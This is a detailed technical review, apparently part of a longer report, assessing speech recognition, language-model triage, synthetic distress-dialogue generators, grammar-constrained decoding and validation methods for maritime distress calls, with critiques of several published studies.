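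The same problem affects spoken calls. The US Coast Guard's *Coast Guard raises awareness of hoaxes amid false distress calls* (2026) counts 156 false distress calls on the Great Lakes between October 2025 and mid-July 2026. Only three were confirmed hoaxes, and the rest could include misunderstandings, accidental transmissions and outdated information. The release does not include the number of genuine calls the district received, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

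Ships rarely send distress alerts by satellite. Inmarsat's *The Future of Maritime Safety Report 2024* (2024) counts 788 distress calls on its networks in 2023, whether real or false. That is an average of 45 per 10,000 vessels, or one call per ship every 222 years. The count excludes calls made over VHF, which small boats are much more likely to use.

### Hoaxes and the danger of dismissing a call

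Software could also try to recognise hoaxes, but mistaking a real call for a hoax can cost lives. On 25 March 1990, two US Coast Guard stations heard a call through heavy static from the fishing vessel *Sol e Mar*, saying it was sinking. They called back and got no answer. About a minute later, somebody said "SOS, I'm sinking" in a laughing tone. HSToday's *Coast Guard Encourages Banding Together to Put a Stop to Hoax Calls* recounts that the stations assumed the two calls were related and treated both as hoaxes. The first call was real, and a father and his 19-year-old son died. Nobody reported them overdue for five days.

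Because of the case, the US Coast Guard now treats every distress broadcast, including suspected hoaxes, as genuine unless proven otherwise. It also notes that a caller may say "help", "trouble" or "sinking" instead of MAYDAY. Software that silently lowered the priority of suspicious calls would reverse this policy.

A transcript contains little evidence for such a judgement anyway. One hoax caller on channel 16, quoted by the US Coast Guard, said "This is a 25-foot speedboat stuck in the middle of Maine" and ended with "S.O.S." The message has no MAYDAY, no name and no proper position, but a frightened beginner might leave out the same things. A radio bearing, or a recording that matches the voice of an earlier hoaxer, would be better evidence, though the next call from that direction could still be real.

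### What the rules on false alerts mean for software

The rules are meant to prevent false alerts without discouraging people from calling for help. Under ITU's *Operational procedures for cancelling false distress alerts* (2023), a crew that sends a VHF alert by mistake should follow the radio's on-screen instructions, or switch the radio off and on again after ten seconds. If the radio can send a digital cancellation, the crew should send one. The crew then calls all stations on channel 16, giving the ship's name three times, its call sign and its MMSI, followed by "please cancel my distress alert of" and the time. Authorities do not normally act against a crew that reports and cancels a false alert, but they may after repeated violations.

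This message could also mislead a classifier, since it contains the words "distress alert" but means that there is no distress. The more serious risk is cancelling the wrong alert. A yacht's crew might press the distress button by accident two minutes after the *Marsh Harrier* sends its alert, then cancel. If static has garbled the yacht's name and MMSI in the cancellation, software that matches it to the alert closest in time could clear the *Marsh Harrier* from the screen. The software should show the cancellation beside any alert with the same MMSI and time, and leave the officer to confirm it with the ship.

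On board, the main obstacle is IMO's *Guidelines for the Avoidance of False Distress Alerts* (2022), which replaced an older version in January 2024. They call for manufacturers to design equipment so that nobody can send a distress alert unintentionally, with the emergency controls separate and partly covered. A language model that could trigger the alert after detecting the word "sinking" on the bridge would bypass that cover. Having the model prompt the mate to decide whether to send one would be safer. The guidelines also call for a light or sound showing that the equipment is transmitting an alert until somebody deactivates it. They require crews to ensure that tests and drills never cause a false alert, so any training mode in such software would have to be unable to transmit.

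An alarm on a watch officer's screen is not a distress alert in this sense, so a false one breaks no radio rule. It becomes a wider problem if the centre relays it to ships. ITU's *Operational procedures for the use of digital selective-calling equipment* (2015) says that a person should start every DSC relay and acknowledgement manually. It also says that nobody should be able to disable the alarm for an incoming distress or urgency call, and that the alarm should only be reset manually. Under these procedures, a model could flag an alert as accidental on the screen but could not silence the alarm. ITU has since replaced the 2015 edition, so developers should check the current wording.

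### Tests of newer language models

Atia and colleagues did not use GPT-4o-mini or any larger model to classify the messages. No one appears to have published a test of how well a 2025 or 2026 language model rates the severity of marine distress calls. Such a test would cost little to run on SeaAlert's public transcripts.

The nearest evidence comes from other emergency services. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to assign one of five priority levels to written transcripts of invented police calls in English and Mandarin. Each call came in two versions that differed only in a detail such as the suspect's religious dress, sex or race. Each model classified each version 30 times in each language, with small changes to the opening and closing words.

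In six scenarios with violence in progress, every model chose the second-highest level whichever version it received. But the paper describes one of the six, a workplace hostage-taking with confirmed casualties, as an example of the highest level, so all the models may have ranked it too low.

In the nine less clear scenarios, the extra detail often changed the answer. Mentioning Muslim dress or a Muslim name raised the average priority given to an abandoned bag at a subway station, but in Mandarin it lowered Claude's priority for a man loitering near a monument by two levels. All 34 average shifts of half a level or more came from these scenarios. That matches SeaAlert's difficulty with urgency and safety messages, and suggests that newer models may still be least reliable on the calls where an officer would most want help.

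Changing the language of a message can also change its urgency rating. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), the small one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model rated a request for help securing loose objects before strong winds as "High" in English and "Critical" in Spanish. The paper shows this example because the answers varied so much, and a larger model might be more consistent. A centre that takes calls in several languages should still test its model on the same emergency in each language.

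Language models' performance in medical triage also varies widely. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites earlier studies in which agreement between language models and human raters ranged from 0.125 to 0.899, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses and two models with a physician's ratings of 1,505 real cases. ChatGPT 4o was wrong by two or more levels in 0.7% of cases, nurses in 1.8% and Grok 3 in 5.0%. Grok 3 rated 36.3% of cases too urgent, while nurses rated 34.5% not urgent enough. A model can therefore outperform trained staff on written cases, but one model's results are weak evidence of how another will perform.

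High scores may also depend on the share of test cases that are emergencies. Six models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* averaged 89% accuracy, but half of the 50 invented cases were emergencies. On a radio channel with one emergency in 1,000 messages, most of these models' alarms could be false.

None of these tests included a damaged radio transcript. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for emergency calls from speakers with Caribbean accents, proposes a sensible rule for such transcripts. If the speech recogniser has low confidence in its transcript, the system raises the call's priority and asks the dispatcher to listen, because unclear speech may be a sign of distress. By contrast, when SeaAlert's sample message about a grounded ship was very noisy, logistic regression labelled it routine with only 39% confidence. On marine radio, TRIDENT's rule would also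 raise the priority of many weak but ordinary calls from distant ships, so developers would need to measure how many extra recordings officers had to replay.

Guey and colleagues' paired method would adapt well to maritime distress calls. A test could keep the flooding, position and number of people the same and change only the caller's nationality or the type of boat. It could also include an inflatable full of migrants, because by the time of the Channel disaster coastguard staff had come to believe that such callers exaggerated, and a model trained on their past decisions could learn the same assumption.

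## Composing a distress call in the required format

Software that composes a distress call has to turn facts, such as the ship's name, its position and what has gone wrong, into speech that follows the rules, whereas software that transcribes or classifies a call starts from words already spoken. The generator built by Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu appears to be the most detailed published attempt at composing calls. Its output is training data for other software, so parts of its design would not suit a live tool.

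### From 100 dialogues to 5,000

The generator uses Self-Instruct, a method in which a language model writes its own training examples after seeing a few written by people. Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu began with 100 dialogues between a ship and a coast guard, ten for each of ten kinds of emergency, including fire, flooding, piracy and a person overboard.

For each new dialogue, the software assembles a list of facts. It takes ship details such as names and MMSIs from American and Danish AIS data. It uses a shoreline map to ensure that the position is at sea, or within a nautical mile of land if the ship has run aground. It finds the nearest landmark, port and harbour in a database of place names. The software randomly leaves out some items, such as the call sign or the minutes of the position.

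Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with eight billion parameters, receives these facts with instructions and five example dialogues. It then writes a conversation, which must pass 26 automatic filters. Some check for required items, such as MAYDAY three times at the start, the ship's name and its coordinates. Others reject invented or contradictory details, such as an MMSI when the list of facts has none, or the wrong distance to a port. A few reject brackets, unfinished sentences and repetition.

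The last filter rejects dialogues that are too similar to earlier ones. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both dialogues in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, and counts its words (L):

Similarity = 2 × L / (words in the first dialogue + words in the second)

Two 150-word dialogues that share 105 words score 0.7, which is too high to pass. Variety is useful in training data, but a live tool should produce nearly the same call every time for the same emergency.

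The software adds accepted dialogues to the pool it draws later examples from, so a flaw that the filters miss can spread to later dialogues. The model took 14,938 attempts to produce 5,000 accepted dialogues, 500 for each kind of emergency. The success rate was 33.47% overall, ranging from 24% for fires to 57% for groundings.

Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu then fine-tuned the model on the accepted dialogues with Low-Rank Adaptation, the method that also worked best on the Irish recordings. They trained a separate set of added values for each kind of emergency. Each set has 671 million values, about 8% of the model's size. They present these small sets as a way to run the system on ships with limited computing power. But all ten sets total 6.7 billion values, so a ship carrying them all would need nearly twice the storage of the original model. Someone would also have to identify the emergency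 and select the matching set before the model could compose anything.

### What fine-tuning achieved

For the final test, the fine-tuned model wrote 100 dialogues for each kind of emergency. It received only a short instruction and the list of facts, with no examples.

| Model and prompt | Dialogues | Passed every filter | Format accuracy | Information accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, five examples | 14,938 | 33.47% | Not reported | Not reported |
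| Original model, no examples | 1,000 | 0% | 0.613 | 0.740 |
| Fine-tuned model, no examples | 1,000 | 88.0% | 0.986 | 0.947 |

The paper reports a pass rate of 87% for the fine-tuned model, but its counts for the ten categories add up to 880 out of 1,000, or 88%. Its information scores for the categories average 0.935 rather than the reported 0.947. Neither difference changes the main result, a large improvement.

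The original model's score of zero makes the improvement look larger than it probably is. In a published example, the model reports a fire and then repeats "We are a motor vessel" until it reaches the length limit. The test had no rule for stopping it earlier, and a dialogue that breaks off mid-sentence fails automatically. The 33.47% rate is a more useful baseline, although it comes from a setting that made the model's word choice more random.

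The fine-tuned model had also learned from dialogues that passed these same filters, so its score measures how well it learned to satisfy the filters rather than how well it follows the official format.

Some of the 120 failures would not matter in a live tool, where it is not a fault for one dialogue to resemble another. A separate count found that 949 of the 1,000 dialogues were sufficiently different from the others, which leaves 51 that were too similar. If that count used the same similarity limit as the filters, up to 51 of the failures may have had no other fault, and at least 69 had a different one. Similarity would account for every failure in the piracy and person-overboard categories. The share of dialogues with a fault that matters at sea would then be between 6.9% and 12%, counting only faults the filters can detect.

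### How little a missing position costs

The two accuracy scores give each check a weight and ignore checks that do not apply. If the list of facts contains no call sign, for example, a dialogue can't lose marks for omitting it. For each check, let w be its weight, a be 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't, and p be 1 if the dialogue passes and 0 if it fails:

Score = Σ(w × a × p) / Σ(w × a)

In other words, the score is the weight of the checks passed divided by the weight of the checks that apply.

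The format weights add up to 10, and the opening MAYDAY has a weight of 1, so a call that omits only MAYDAY scores 0.9. A thousand calls that all lacked MAYDAY could therefore average 0.9 for format accuracy, which sounds like a good result.

The same problem affects information accuracy. The ship's coordinates have a weight of 2 out of a total of roughly 15 to 20, depending on which checks apply, so a call without coordinates still scores roughly 0.9. A compass direction from the nearest landmark, such as "south west", has the same weight. An invented MMSI could send an officer to the wrong vessel's records, but its penalty is 1, half the penalty for omitting the type of ship.

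The compass direction probably explains some of the lost marks. In the category for undesignated distress, 91 of 100 dialogues passed every filter, yet the average information score was 0.902. If all 91 had received full marks, the average would have been at least 0.91, even if the other nine had scored zero. Some passing dialogues must therefore have lost marks on something the filters do not check. Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu include the compass direction in the score but have no filter for it.

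A rescue service cannot learn from either average how many calls lacked a position. Counting how often each fault occurs would show this, and anyone could do so because the generated dialogues are public.

### An accepted call, line by line

One fine-tuned dialogue that passed every filter is about a fire on the cargo ship *MSC Ruby*. The table compares the dialogue with the treaty's format and the standard phrases in IMO's resolution.

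| Part | Official format or phrase | *MSC Ruby* dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | MAYDAY three times | Three times |
| Ship's name | Three times after THIS IS | Once |
| Identification | Call sign, then MMSI if a DSC alert came first | MMSI, then call sign |
| Start of the message | MAYDAY, then name, call sign and MMSI again | Missing |
| Coordinates | Degrees and minutes, in separate digits | "thirty-seven degrees South, one hundred thirty-eight degrees East" |
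| Position from a landmark, if used | Bearing in degrees, and distance | "south west of Cape Lannes" |
| Nature of distress | "I am on fire" | "We have a fire in the cargo hold" |
| Help required | For example, "I require fire fighting assistance" | "We need immediate assistance" |
| People on board | Optional | Ten |
| Coast guard's first reply | MAYDAY, ship, THIS IS, station, RECEIVED, MAYDAY | "We read you loud and clear" |

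An officer would understand this call, and a real call could easily be worse, but it is a poor example of the official format, particularly because it gives the ship's name only once. The coast guard in the dialogue never asks whether dangerous goods are on fire, although the standard phrases include that question and the fire is in a cargo hold.

Most of these departures probably come from the original examples. One published example, also about a fire, gives the ship's name only once and has no second MAYDAY. The filters could not have corrected this, because they check only that the dialogue opens with three MAYDAYs and that the name appears in the next sentence. None of the 26 filters compares the wording with the standard phrases, so "Roger that" passes. The departures in how numbers are spoken are deliberate. The software randomly decides whether a dialogue must use separate digits,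 because real callers do not always do so.

One filter, which rejects any dialogue that repeats a sentence of more than three words, could reject a call that follows the treaty. The official format gives the ship's MMSI twice after a DSC alert, so a dialogue that put the MMSI in a sentence of its own both times would fail.

The *MSC Ruby* dialogue also shows why the generator should not compose real calls. The model was given no crew number, but it wrote that ten people were on board and three were injured. Such details make training data more realistic, but in a real distress call they might lead rescuers to end a search after finding ten people when twelve had been on board. The filters for invented details cover only a few items, such as identity numbers, ship type and cargo, and they have no true crew number to compare with the text.

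### Positions that pass and positions that fail

A position in whole degrees is almost useless to rescuers. If the *MSC Ruby*'s minutes are missing, the ship could be anywhere between 37 and 38 degrees south and between 138 and 139 degrees east. A degree of latitude is 60 nautical miles, while a degree of longitude gets shorter towards the poles:

Area = 60 × 60 × cos(37.5°) ≈ 2,860 square nautical miles

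The whole-degree position covers about 9,800 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Cyprus. With minutes to one decimal place, the area would be about 185 metres by 147 metres. The coordinates filter accepts the whole-degree position because the software had removed the minutes from the list of facts, so the two match.

The landmark does not narrow this down much. "South west" on an eight-point compass covers 45 degrees, an arc about 42 nautical miles long at a distance of 54 nautical miles. That distance was in the list of facts but not in the dialogue. In the standard form, the position would read "bearing 225 degrees from Cape Lannes, distance 54 nautical miles".

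The stated coordinates also contradict the position given relative to Cape Lannes. The cape is near 37 degrees 10 minutes south, 139 degrees 45 minutes east, so the point at exactly 37 degrees south, 138 degrees east is about 84 nautical miles almost due west of it. The missing minutes explain the contradiction. A ship 54 nautical miles south-west of the cape would be at about 37 degrees 48 minutes south, 138 degrees 57 minutes east, and dropping those minutes gives the coordinates in the call. None of the filters compares the two descriptions.

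A rejected dialogue shows the opposite mistake. The passenger ship *Stella Borealis* reports a fire about 12 nautical miles south-east of Praia dos Molhes, in Brazil, but the filter rejected the dialogue because it gives no coordinates. The required coordinates were 32 degrees south, 51 degrees west, again without minutes, which is about 50 nautical miles from the position the ship reports. The reported position was much more useful than the required one.

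Since the treaty sometimes allows a known place instead of coordinates, a filter that followed the rules would accept either form and then check whether it was precise enough to guide a search. The *Stella Borealis* dialogue also wrongly gave the number of passengers as "one hundred forty-eight" instead of in separate digits, as the facts required. The paper mentions only the coordinates, possibly because the software stops at the first failure.

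### Fixed templates

A crew does not need a language model to make a distress call in the right format. The British government's *GMDSS VHF DSC procedures for small boat users* contains a script with blanks for the ship's name, position, nature of distress and other details. The script already includes both MAYDAYs and an instruction to say the name three times, so anyone who reads it from top to bottom will include them.

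Software could fill in most of the details from equipment already on board. DSC alerts already get the MMSI and position this way, and according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2024), they need no other inputs. The optional code for the type of emergency comes from a list of 11 in ITU's DSC standard. The list covers all ten types in the Fraunhofer generator plus abandoning ship. Under the standard, operators should be able to compose only the specified types of message.

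The mate on the *Marsh Harrier* could select "flooding" and enter "pumps" and "six persons". The software would add the stored name, call sign and MMSI, take the position from the satellite receiver, and split each number into separate digits. With the master's authority, a speech synthesiser could then read out the call while the mate got people into lifejackets.

A template guarantees that every part of the call appears in the right order and that the fixed wording is what its designers wrote, but not that the details in the blanks are correct. The US Coast Guard describes a fatal accident on a fishing vessel whose DSC radio was not properly configured with its GPS. A template filled in from that radio would have had no position to include. The master managed to broadcast the position by voice before the vessel sank, but a working connection would have left more time to get off.

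Designers have to decide what the software does when information such as the position is missing. The safest choice is to ask the mate for the position and, if the mate doesn't answer, transmit the rest of the call with "position unknown". Reading out an old position as if it were current would be worse, so if the software has only an old position, it should include the time the receiver recorded it.

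Templates also work badly for emergencies that nobody anticipated. The IMO's phrases for undesignated distress cover problems with cargo, engines or navigation, and leave a blank for anything else. If a chemical leak has made half the crew unconscious, the mate must describe it in ordinary words. Templates should make this easy, because the unusual details may determine which rescuers to send.

A template's regularity is a disadvantage in training data. DLR's *MARTTS* (2026) combines templates with a language model in a set of 240 synthetic dialogues. The templates, based on the standard phrases, provide the structure, the model generates the scenarios, and AIS data supplies names, MMSIs and positions. DLR then converted the text to synthetic speech and added ship noise, dropouts and the clicks of a radio switching on and off. This is a sensible division of work for testing speech recognisers,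 because the model adds variety without having to reproduce the format.

### Restricting a model with a grammar

Another approach, grammar-constrained decoding, lets the language model write the call but keeps it within the required format. Developers write a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted output. Before the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word), the software removes tokens that could not lead to a permitted output and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1.

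A distress-call grammar could require three MAYDAYs, then "this is", then the ship's name. It could also require exactly nine digits for an MMSI and prevent the minutes of a position from exceeding 59. The grammars normally used for this purpose can require a name in three places, but they cannot make the second and third match the first if the name isn't fixed in advance. Developers can solve this by writing the ship's actual name into the grammar before the model starts, which makes that part of the grammar a template.

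The software that enforces a grammar may itself have faults. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, cite earlier work showing that some fast methods produced forbidden output or blocked permitted output. They then used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that one method allows, after any valid beginning, exactly those tokens that can still lead to a valid ending.

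The proof by Bhat and colleagues exposed a bug in the published design that could let a model stop in the middle of an item, and they corrected it. Their proof depends on several assumptions, including that spaces between items do not affect the meaning. It covers only the choice of each token, so a length limit could still cut off a call.

Even perfect enforcement of the grammar guarantees only that the call is in the right format. Suppose the correct latitude is 54 degrees 12 minutes and, for the first digit of the minutes, the model gives "7" a probability of 50%, "1" a probability of 30% and "2" a probability of 20%. The grammar removes "7", because minutes cannot be in the seventies, and rescaling the remaining probabilities raises "1" to 60% and "2" to 40%.

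The correct digit has become twice as likely, but so has a plausible wrong one. Without the grammar, half of the outputs would have contained an impossible position, which a simple check could catch before transmission. The grammar prevents impossible positions, but 40% of the outputs are now wrong and nobody can detect the error from the text. A low total probability for the permitted tokens is therefore a useful sign of uncertainty, and software could prompt the mate to confirm the number instead of choosing one.

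Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove the general version of the first effect. If Z is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to permitted tokens at each step towards the right answer, then:

Chance of the right answer with the grammar = chance without it / Z

Z can't exceed 1, so the grammar never lowers the chance of the right answer. The result assumes that the prompt, the output format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, and that the grammar permits the right answer. That last condition could easily fail in a distress call. If the grammar requires nine digits for the MMSI, the model will produce nine digits even for a boat that has no MMSI. A grammar for distress calls needs to permit "unknown" in every field that may be empty, and to permit positions relative to a landmark.

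Experiments on other tasks show that a model's output can have the correct form but wrong or missing content. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting details from a receipt. Grammars made the structure of every output valid and often also corrected the content, for instance by forcing a price to be a number. But when a task required a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search, with or without a grammar. Another model requested both, but the text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The equivalent in a distress call would be a request for help that was in the correct place but did not say what help the ship needed.

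*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a more alarming result. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid, whether the prompt only described the required format or software enforced it, but enforcement reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. In one case, a 30-minute meeting became 180 minutes long. Of the 104 wrong entries produced under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration.

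Nguyen and colleagues attribute most losses of this kind to differences in the prompt or output format, not to the removal of tokens. In their tests of open models, enforcing a format maintained or improved accuracy when nothing else changed. Ray's calendar result fits this explanation. If a model's output is already valid at every step, the grammar removes none of its tokens, so some other difference, such as spacing or the order of the fields, probably caused the drop. Either way, adding a grammar can change the numbers in a call, so the developer has to check them again with the grammar in place.

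No one appears to have published a test of grammar-constrained distress calls. These experiments used mathematics, word puzzles and office tasks, and mostly small models. Small models are relevant because a ship may have to run one without an internet connection, but the effects could be quite different in size for distress calls.

### Retrieving stored phrases

Software can also look up suitable wording instead of composing it from memory. *AI-Driven Conversational Voice Communication for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Kim, Ku and colleagues, ICAIIC conference, 2025) describes such a system, built in South Korea for crewless ships. The system is meant to answer requests for information or action from other ships and traffic centres.

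Whisper transcribes the request. A search program then compares it with stored scenarios based on the standard phrases and selects the most similar one. The program uses a Korean language tool to split words into their parts, and gives rare words more weight than common ones. Llama 3.1 8B combines the selected scenario with AIS data to write a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. Everything runs on one computer on the ship, without an internet connection. Transcribing a ten-second recording takes 0.4 seconds on average, and the search takes about four seconds.

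Kim and colleagues report that 96.3% of the replies were appropriate. They do not report how they judged the replies or how many cases they tested, so the figure could come from as few as 27 replies, 26 of them appropriate. The tests were in Korean and used microphone audio, with its frequency range narrowed and some white noise added to imitate VHF. Whisper's word error rate was 8.2%, far below its rates on real marine radio.

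The system also made many errors when a request fell outside the stored scenarios. Kim and colleagues warn that real radio traffic often departs from standard expressions, and that using the system at sea "could result in significant confusion". Distress calls are especially likely to contain nonstandard wording, because the caller may be frightened and the emergency unusual.

Retrieval guarantees standard wording only if the software transmits the stored phrase unchanged. In the Korean system, the language model writes the final reply, so it can alter the phrase or add to it. Retrieval can also return the wrong phrase. "Fire is under control" and "fire is not under control" share nearly all their words, so a search based on shared words will rank them close together despite their opposite meanings.

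A safer design for the *Marsh Harrier* would limit the model to matching the mate's description to entries in the list of standard phrases. If the mate said "the engine room's filling up and the pumps can't keep up", the model could suggest "I am flooding in the engine room" and "I cannot control flooding". The software would show both phrases in full for the mate to accept or reject individually, and a template would add the accepted ones to the call. Numbers would come only from the ship's instruments or the mate. If no phrase fitted, the software would leave that part blank and the mate would describe the emergency by voice.

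## Expert validation and how many test calls are needed

Automatic checks can count missing positions and invented MMSIs, but only watch officers can judge whether they would understand a call and send the right help. The two main studies of language models and distress calls both included some human review, but each relied on a single person.

### One expert and one reviewer

Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu picked ten generated dialogues at random for each kind of emergency. A maritime expert rated their coherence from 1 (confusing, with no clear message) to 5 (fully coherent, with all relevant information).

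The published averages are 0.104 for the original model and 0.83 for the fine-tuned one, which the paper presents as a 698% improvement. These averages cannot be on the same scale. If the researchers had divided every rating by 5, the lowest possible score would be 0.2. The original model's scores of 0.10 to 0.12 make sense only if they divided by a larger number, probably 10. The fine-tuned scores fit division by 5. Ten whole-number ratings averaged and divided by 5 always give a multiple of 0.02, and all ten published scores are multiples of 0.02, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times.

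If so, the expert gave the original model an average of 1.04 points out of 5 and the fine-tuned model about 4.1. That is still a large improvement, but it is fourfold rather than eightfold. Anyone can check this against the individual ratings, which are public.

A coherence rating also misses faults that matter in a rescue. The expert gave full marks to a call from the motor vessel *Sea Pilot*, whose stated position is 63 degrees north, 161 degrees west. The software had left out the minutes, so the position falls in Alaska, roughly 30 nautical miles inland. The coordinates alone would mislead rescuers, though they could also use the caller's stated distance and direction from a headland.

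The facts printed beside the paper's example of a dialogue rated 1 describe the *St Paul*, off South Africa, but the caller is the *Resurgent*, near the Solomon Islands, with the MMSI "454". The expert commented only on the repetition and the lack of a reply from the coast guard. The printed facts may belong to another dialogue. If they don't, the expert's comment leaves out the wrong ship and location.

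The expert's ratings and the automatic scores rank the categories differently. Groundings had the highest score for information accuracy and the lowest for coherence. Sinkings had the highest score for coherence but were below average for information accuracy. The correlation across categories is about −0.55. With only ten categories this could be chance, but it gives no support for using one measure in place of the other.

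SeaAlert's reviewer checked 48 messages that Atia and colleagues chose, making 323 decisions about whether individual fields were consistent with the stored details. The reviewer did not assess whether the messages were realistic or whether an officer would agree with their severity labels.

Neither team describes its reviewer's experience at sea or in a rescue centre, or says whether the reviewer knew which model had produced the text. Neither had a second person repeat the review, so neither could measure agreement between reviewers. Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu acknowledge that the ratings may depend on the assessor's knowledge and interpretation. With only one rater, an average of 4.1 could mean that the dialogues were good or that the expert rated them generously.

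### Who should rate the calls

Who should rate the output depends on what the software does. Watch officers should judge transcripts, extracted fields and severity labels, because they would act on them. Masters and mates are better placed to judge whether a crew could use a prompt in an emergency. Radio instructors should check the format, because they are used to hearing procedural mistakes. The raters should have different first languages, and none should work for the developer.

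At least two people should rate each call independently, with a third to settle disagreements. They should not know which system produced a text, or whether a call is real or synthetic. When the task is extraction, they should listen to the audio and write down the ship's name and position before they see the software's answer, because reading a name first makes them more likely to hear it.

Air traffic control is a useful comparison because it has similar radio problems and more research. In *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026) tested software that monitors speech for breaches of procedure. They marked every breach in the busiest hour from each of three days at an American airport, using the audio and aircraft tracks without seeing the software's output, and found 12. Reviewing whole hours takes much longer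 than reviewing the software's alarms, but it is the only way to find the breaches the software missed.

Raters also need to score each critical field separately. Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, tested a model that extracts call signs, commands and values such as altitudes from transcripts. Its F1 score was 0.955 for call signs but only about 0.67 for commands and for values. It got every field right in 21 of 56 samples. A rescue service that saw only the call-sign score would not know that most samples contained an error.

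Chung blames many of the errors on inconsistent reference labels, and some of the labels are wrong. One refers to runway "one four three", although runway numbers have only two digits. But Chung does not report how many of the 35 imperfect samples had a faulty label, so the model's share of the errors is unknown. If two people had labelled the samples independently before the test, they would probably have caught many of these problems.

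People need to be tested too, because a machine's score is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. Chung cites an earlier study of readback errors, in which a pilot repeats an instruction incorrectly. People judged these exchanges with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for an automated system.

Careful transcribers disagree about what they hear. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), two people's transcripts of the same American radio programmes differed by 2.57% of words, and the software's transcripts differed from people's by 5.14%. Broadcast speech is far clearer than speech from a handheld VHF radio in a liferaft. The published marine tests do not appear to measure how much human transcribers disagree, so some of the errors they report may be in words that two listeners would also have heard differently.

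### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of decisions on which two raters agree, but this includes agreement by luck. If both raters approve 90% of calls at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

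SeaAlert's review provides enough information for an example, although one of the two raters was a language model, Claude Sonnet. The human reviewer judged 58.8% of the fields consistent with the stored details, and Claude agreed with the reviewer on 86.1% of the decisions. The example assumes that Claude also judged 58.8% of the fields consistent.

- Both would say "consistent" by chance 0.588 × 0.588 = 34.6% of the time.
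- Both would say "inconsistent" by chance 0.412 × 0.412 = 17.0% of the time.
- Chance agreement is therefore 51.6%.
- Kappa = (0.861 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.71.

Atia and colleagues do not report Claude's actual share. Claude and the reviewer disagreed on 13.9% of decisions, so the share must lie between about 45% and 73%. Kappa stays between 0.70 and 0.73 across that range, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. Kappa may be too high, though, if the reviewer saw Claude's decisions before making their own.

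Kappa also needs to be calculated separately for each field. The reviewer judged the nature of the incident consistent in 91.7% of cases. If two raters each judged it consistent at that rate, they would agree 85% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only 0.34. Pooling this field with the MMSI, where most answers were inconsistent, could hide that low kappa.

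Weighted kappa is more suitable for severity labels than unweighted kappa because it counts a disagreement between distress and routine as worse than one between distress and urgency. If experienced officers often disagree about which messages are urgent, the developer should fix the definitions before attributing errors to the classifier.

### Why synthetic calls are not enough

Speech recognition can be far less accurate on real radio than on simulated speech. Chung's model had a word error rate of 1.18% on what appear to be simulator recordings of air traffic controllers. After further training, its best rate on real Czech air traffic radio was 16.70%, about 14 times as high. The speakers and the training also differed, so the radio channel does not account for the whole gap.

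Luvini and colleagues saw a similar drop. The part of their software that applies the rules gave the right verdict in all 1,495 synthetic cases. On three hours of real traffic, the complete system caught 11 of the 12 breaches and raised three false alarms. The synthetic cases tested only the logic because their events were already in the correct form, while the real traffic also tested the speech recogniser and the language model that turn speech into those events.

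A test on real recordings can still be too easy if researchers discard the difficult ones. Chung left out utterances of fewer than four words because short ones can distort the error rate. On channel 16, that rule would discard a call from someone who managed to say only "Mayday, Mayday, Mayday". *ATCCaps* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes 203 hours of real air traffic speech. Its training and validation sets include only clips with a fairly strong signal, and every clip in the collection had to show evidence of a known call sign. These rules are reasonable for teaching a model to recognise call signs, but a distress test built the same way would leave out weak calls and unknown boats.

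Li and colleagues also follow two practices that a marine test should copy. They put later months in the validation set, so the model cannot train on recordings from the same period. They analyse call signs that appeared in training separately from those that did not. This separation matters at sea because a recogniser may do well on ferries that appear daily in its training recordings and badly on a visiting yacht.

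Exercises in a ship simulator, like those Lall and Liu recorded in Singapore, are a useful middle step. They involve mariners with real accents working under some time pressure, and the organisers know the correct position. However, the participants know they are safe, so the exercises don't reproduce the fear of someone in real danger.

### Privacy and secrecy

Real recordings are hard to obtain in aviation too, where Luvini and colleagues cite legal and regulatory limits. A distress call can reveal a caller's name, phone number and injuries, and the voice alone may identify the person. European Union law treats a recording of an identifiable caller as personal data, and it protects details of injuries more strictly, as health data. The duty of secrecy in the Radio Regulations may also apply to researchers who listen to the recordings. Some recordings will be evidence in an investigation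 or contain the last words of someone who died.

The usual solution is to remove identifying details, but here the ship's name, MMSI and position are the details under test. Covering them with a beep would make the recording useless for testing whether the software gets them right.

A rescue service could instead test the software on site, where it keeps its recordings. Fraunhofer CML offers a version of marFM that works without an internet connection, so a centre could test it without sending audio elsewhere. The centre could then publish the number of errors of each type without releasing the recordings. For tests elsewhere, trainee officers could re-record real calls over a radio with the names and numbers changed. This would preserve the hesitations and missing details but lose some of the original fear and static.

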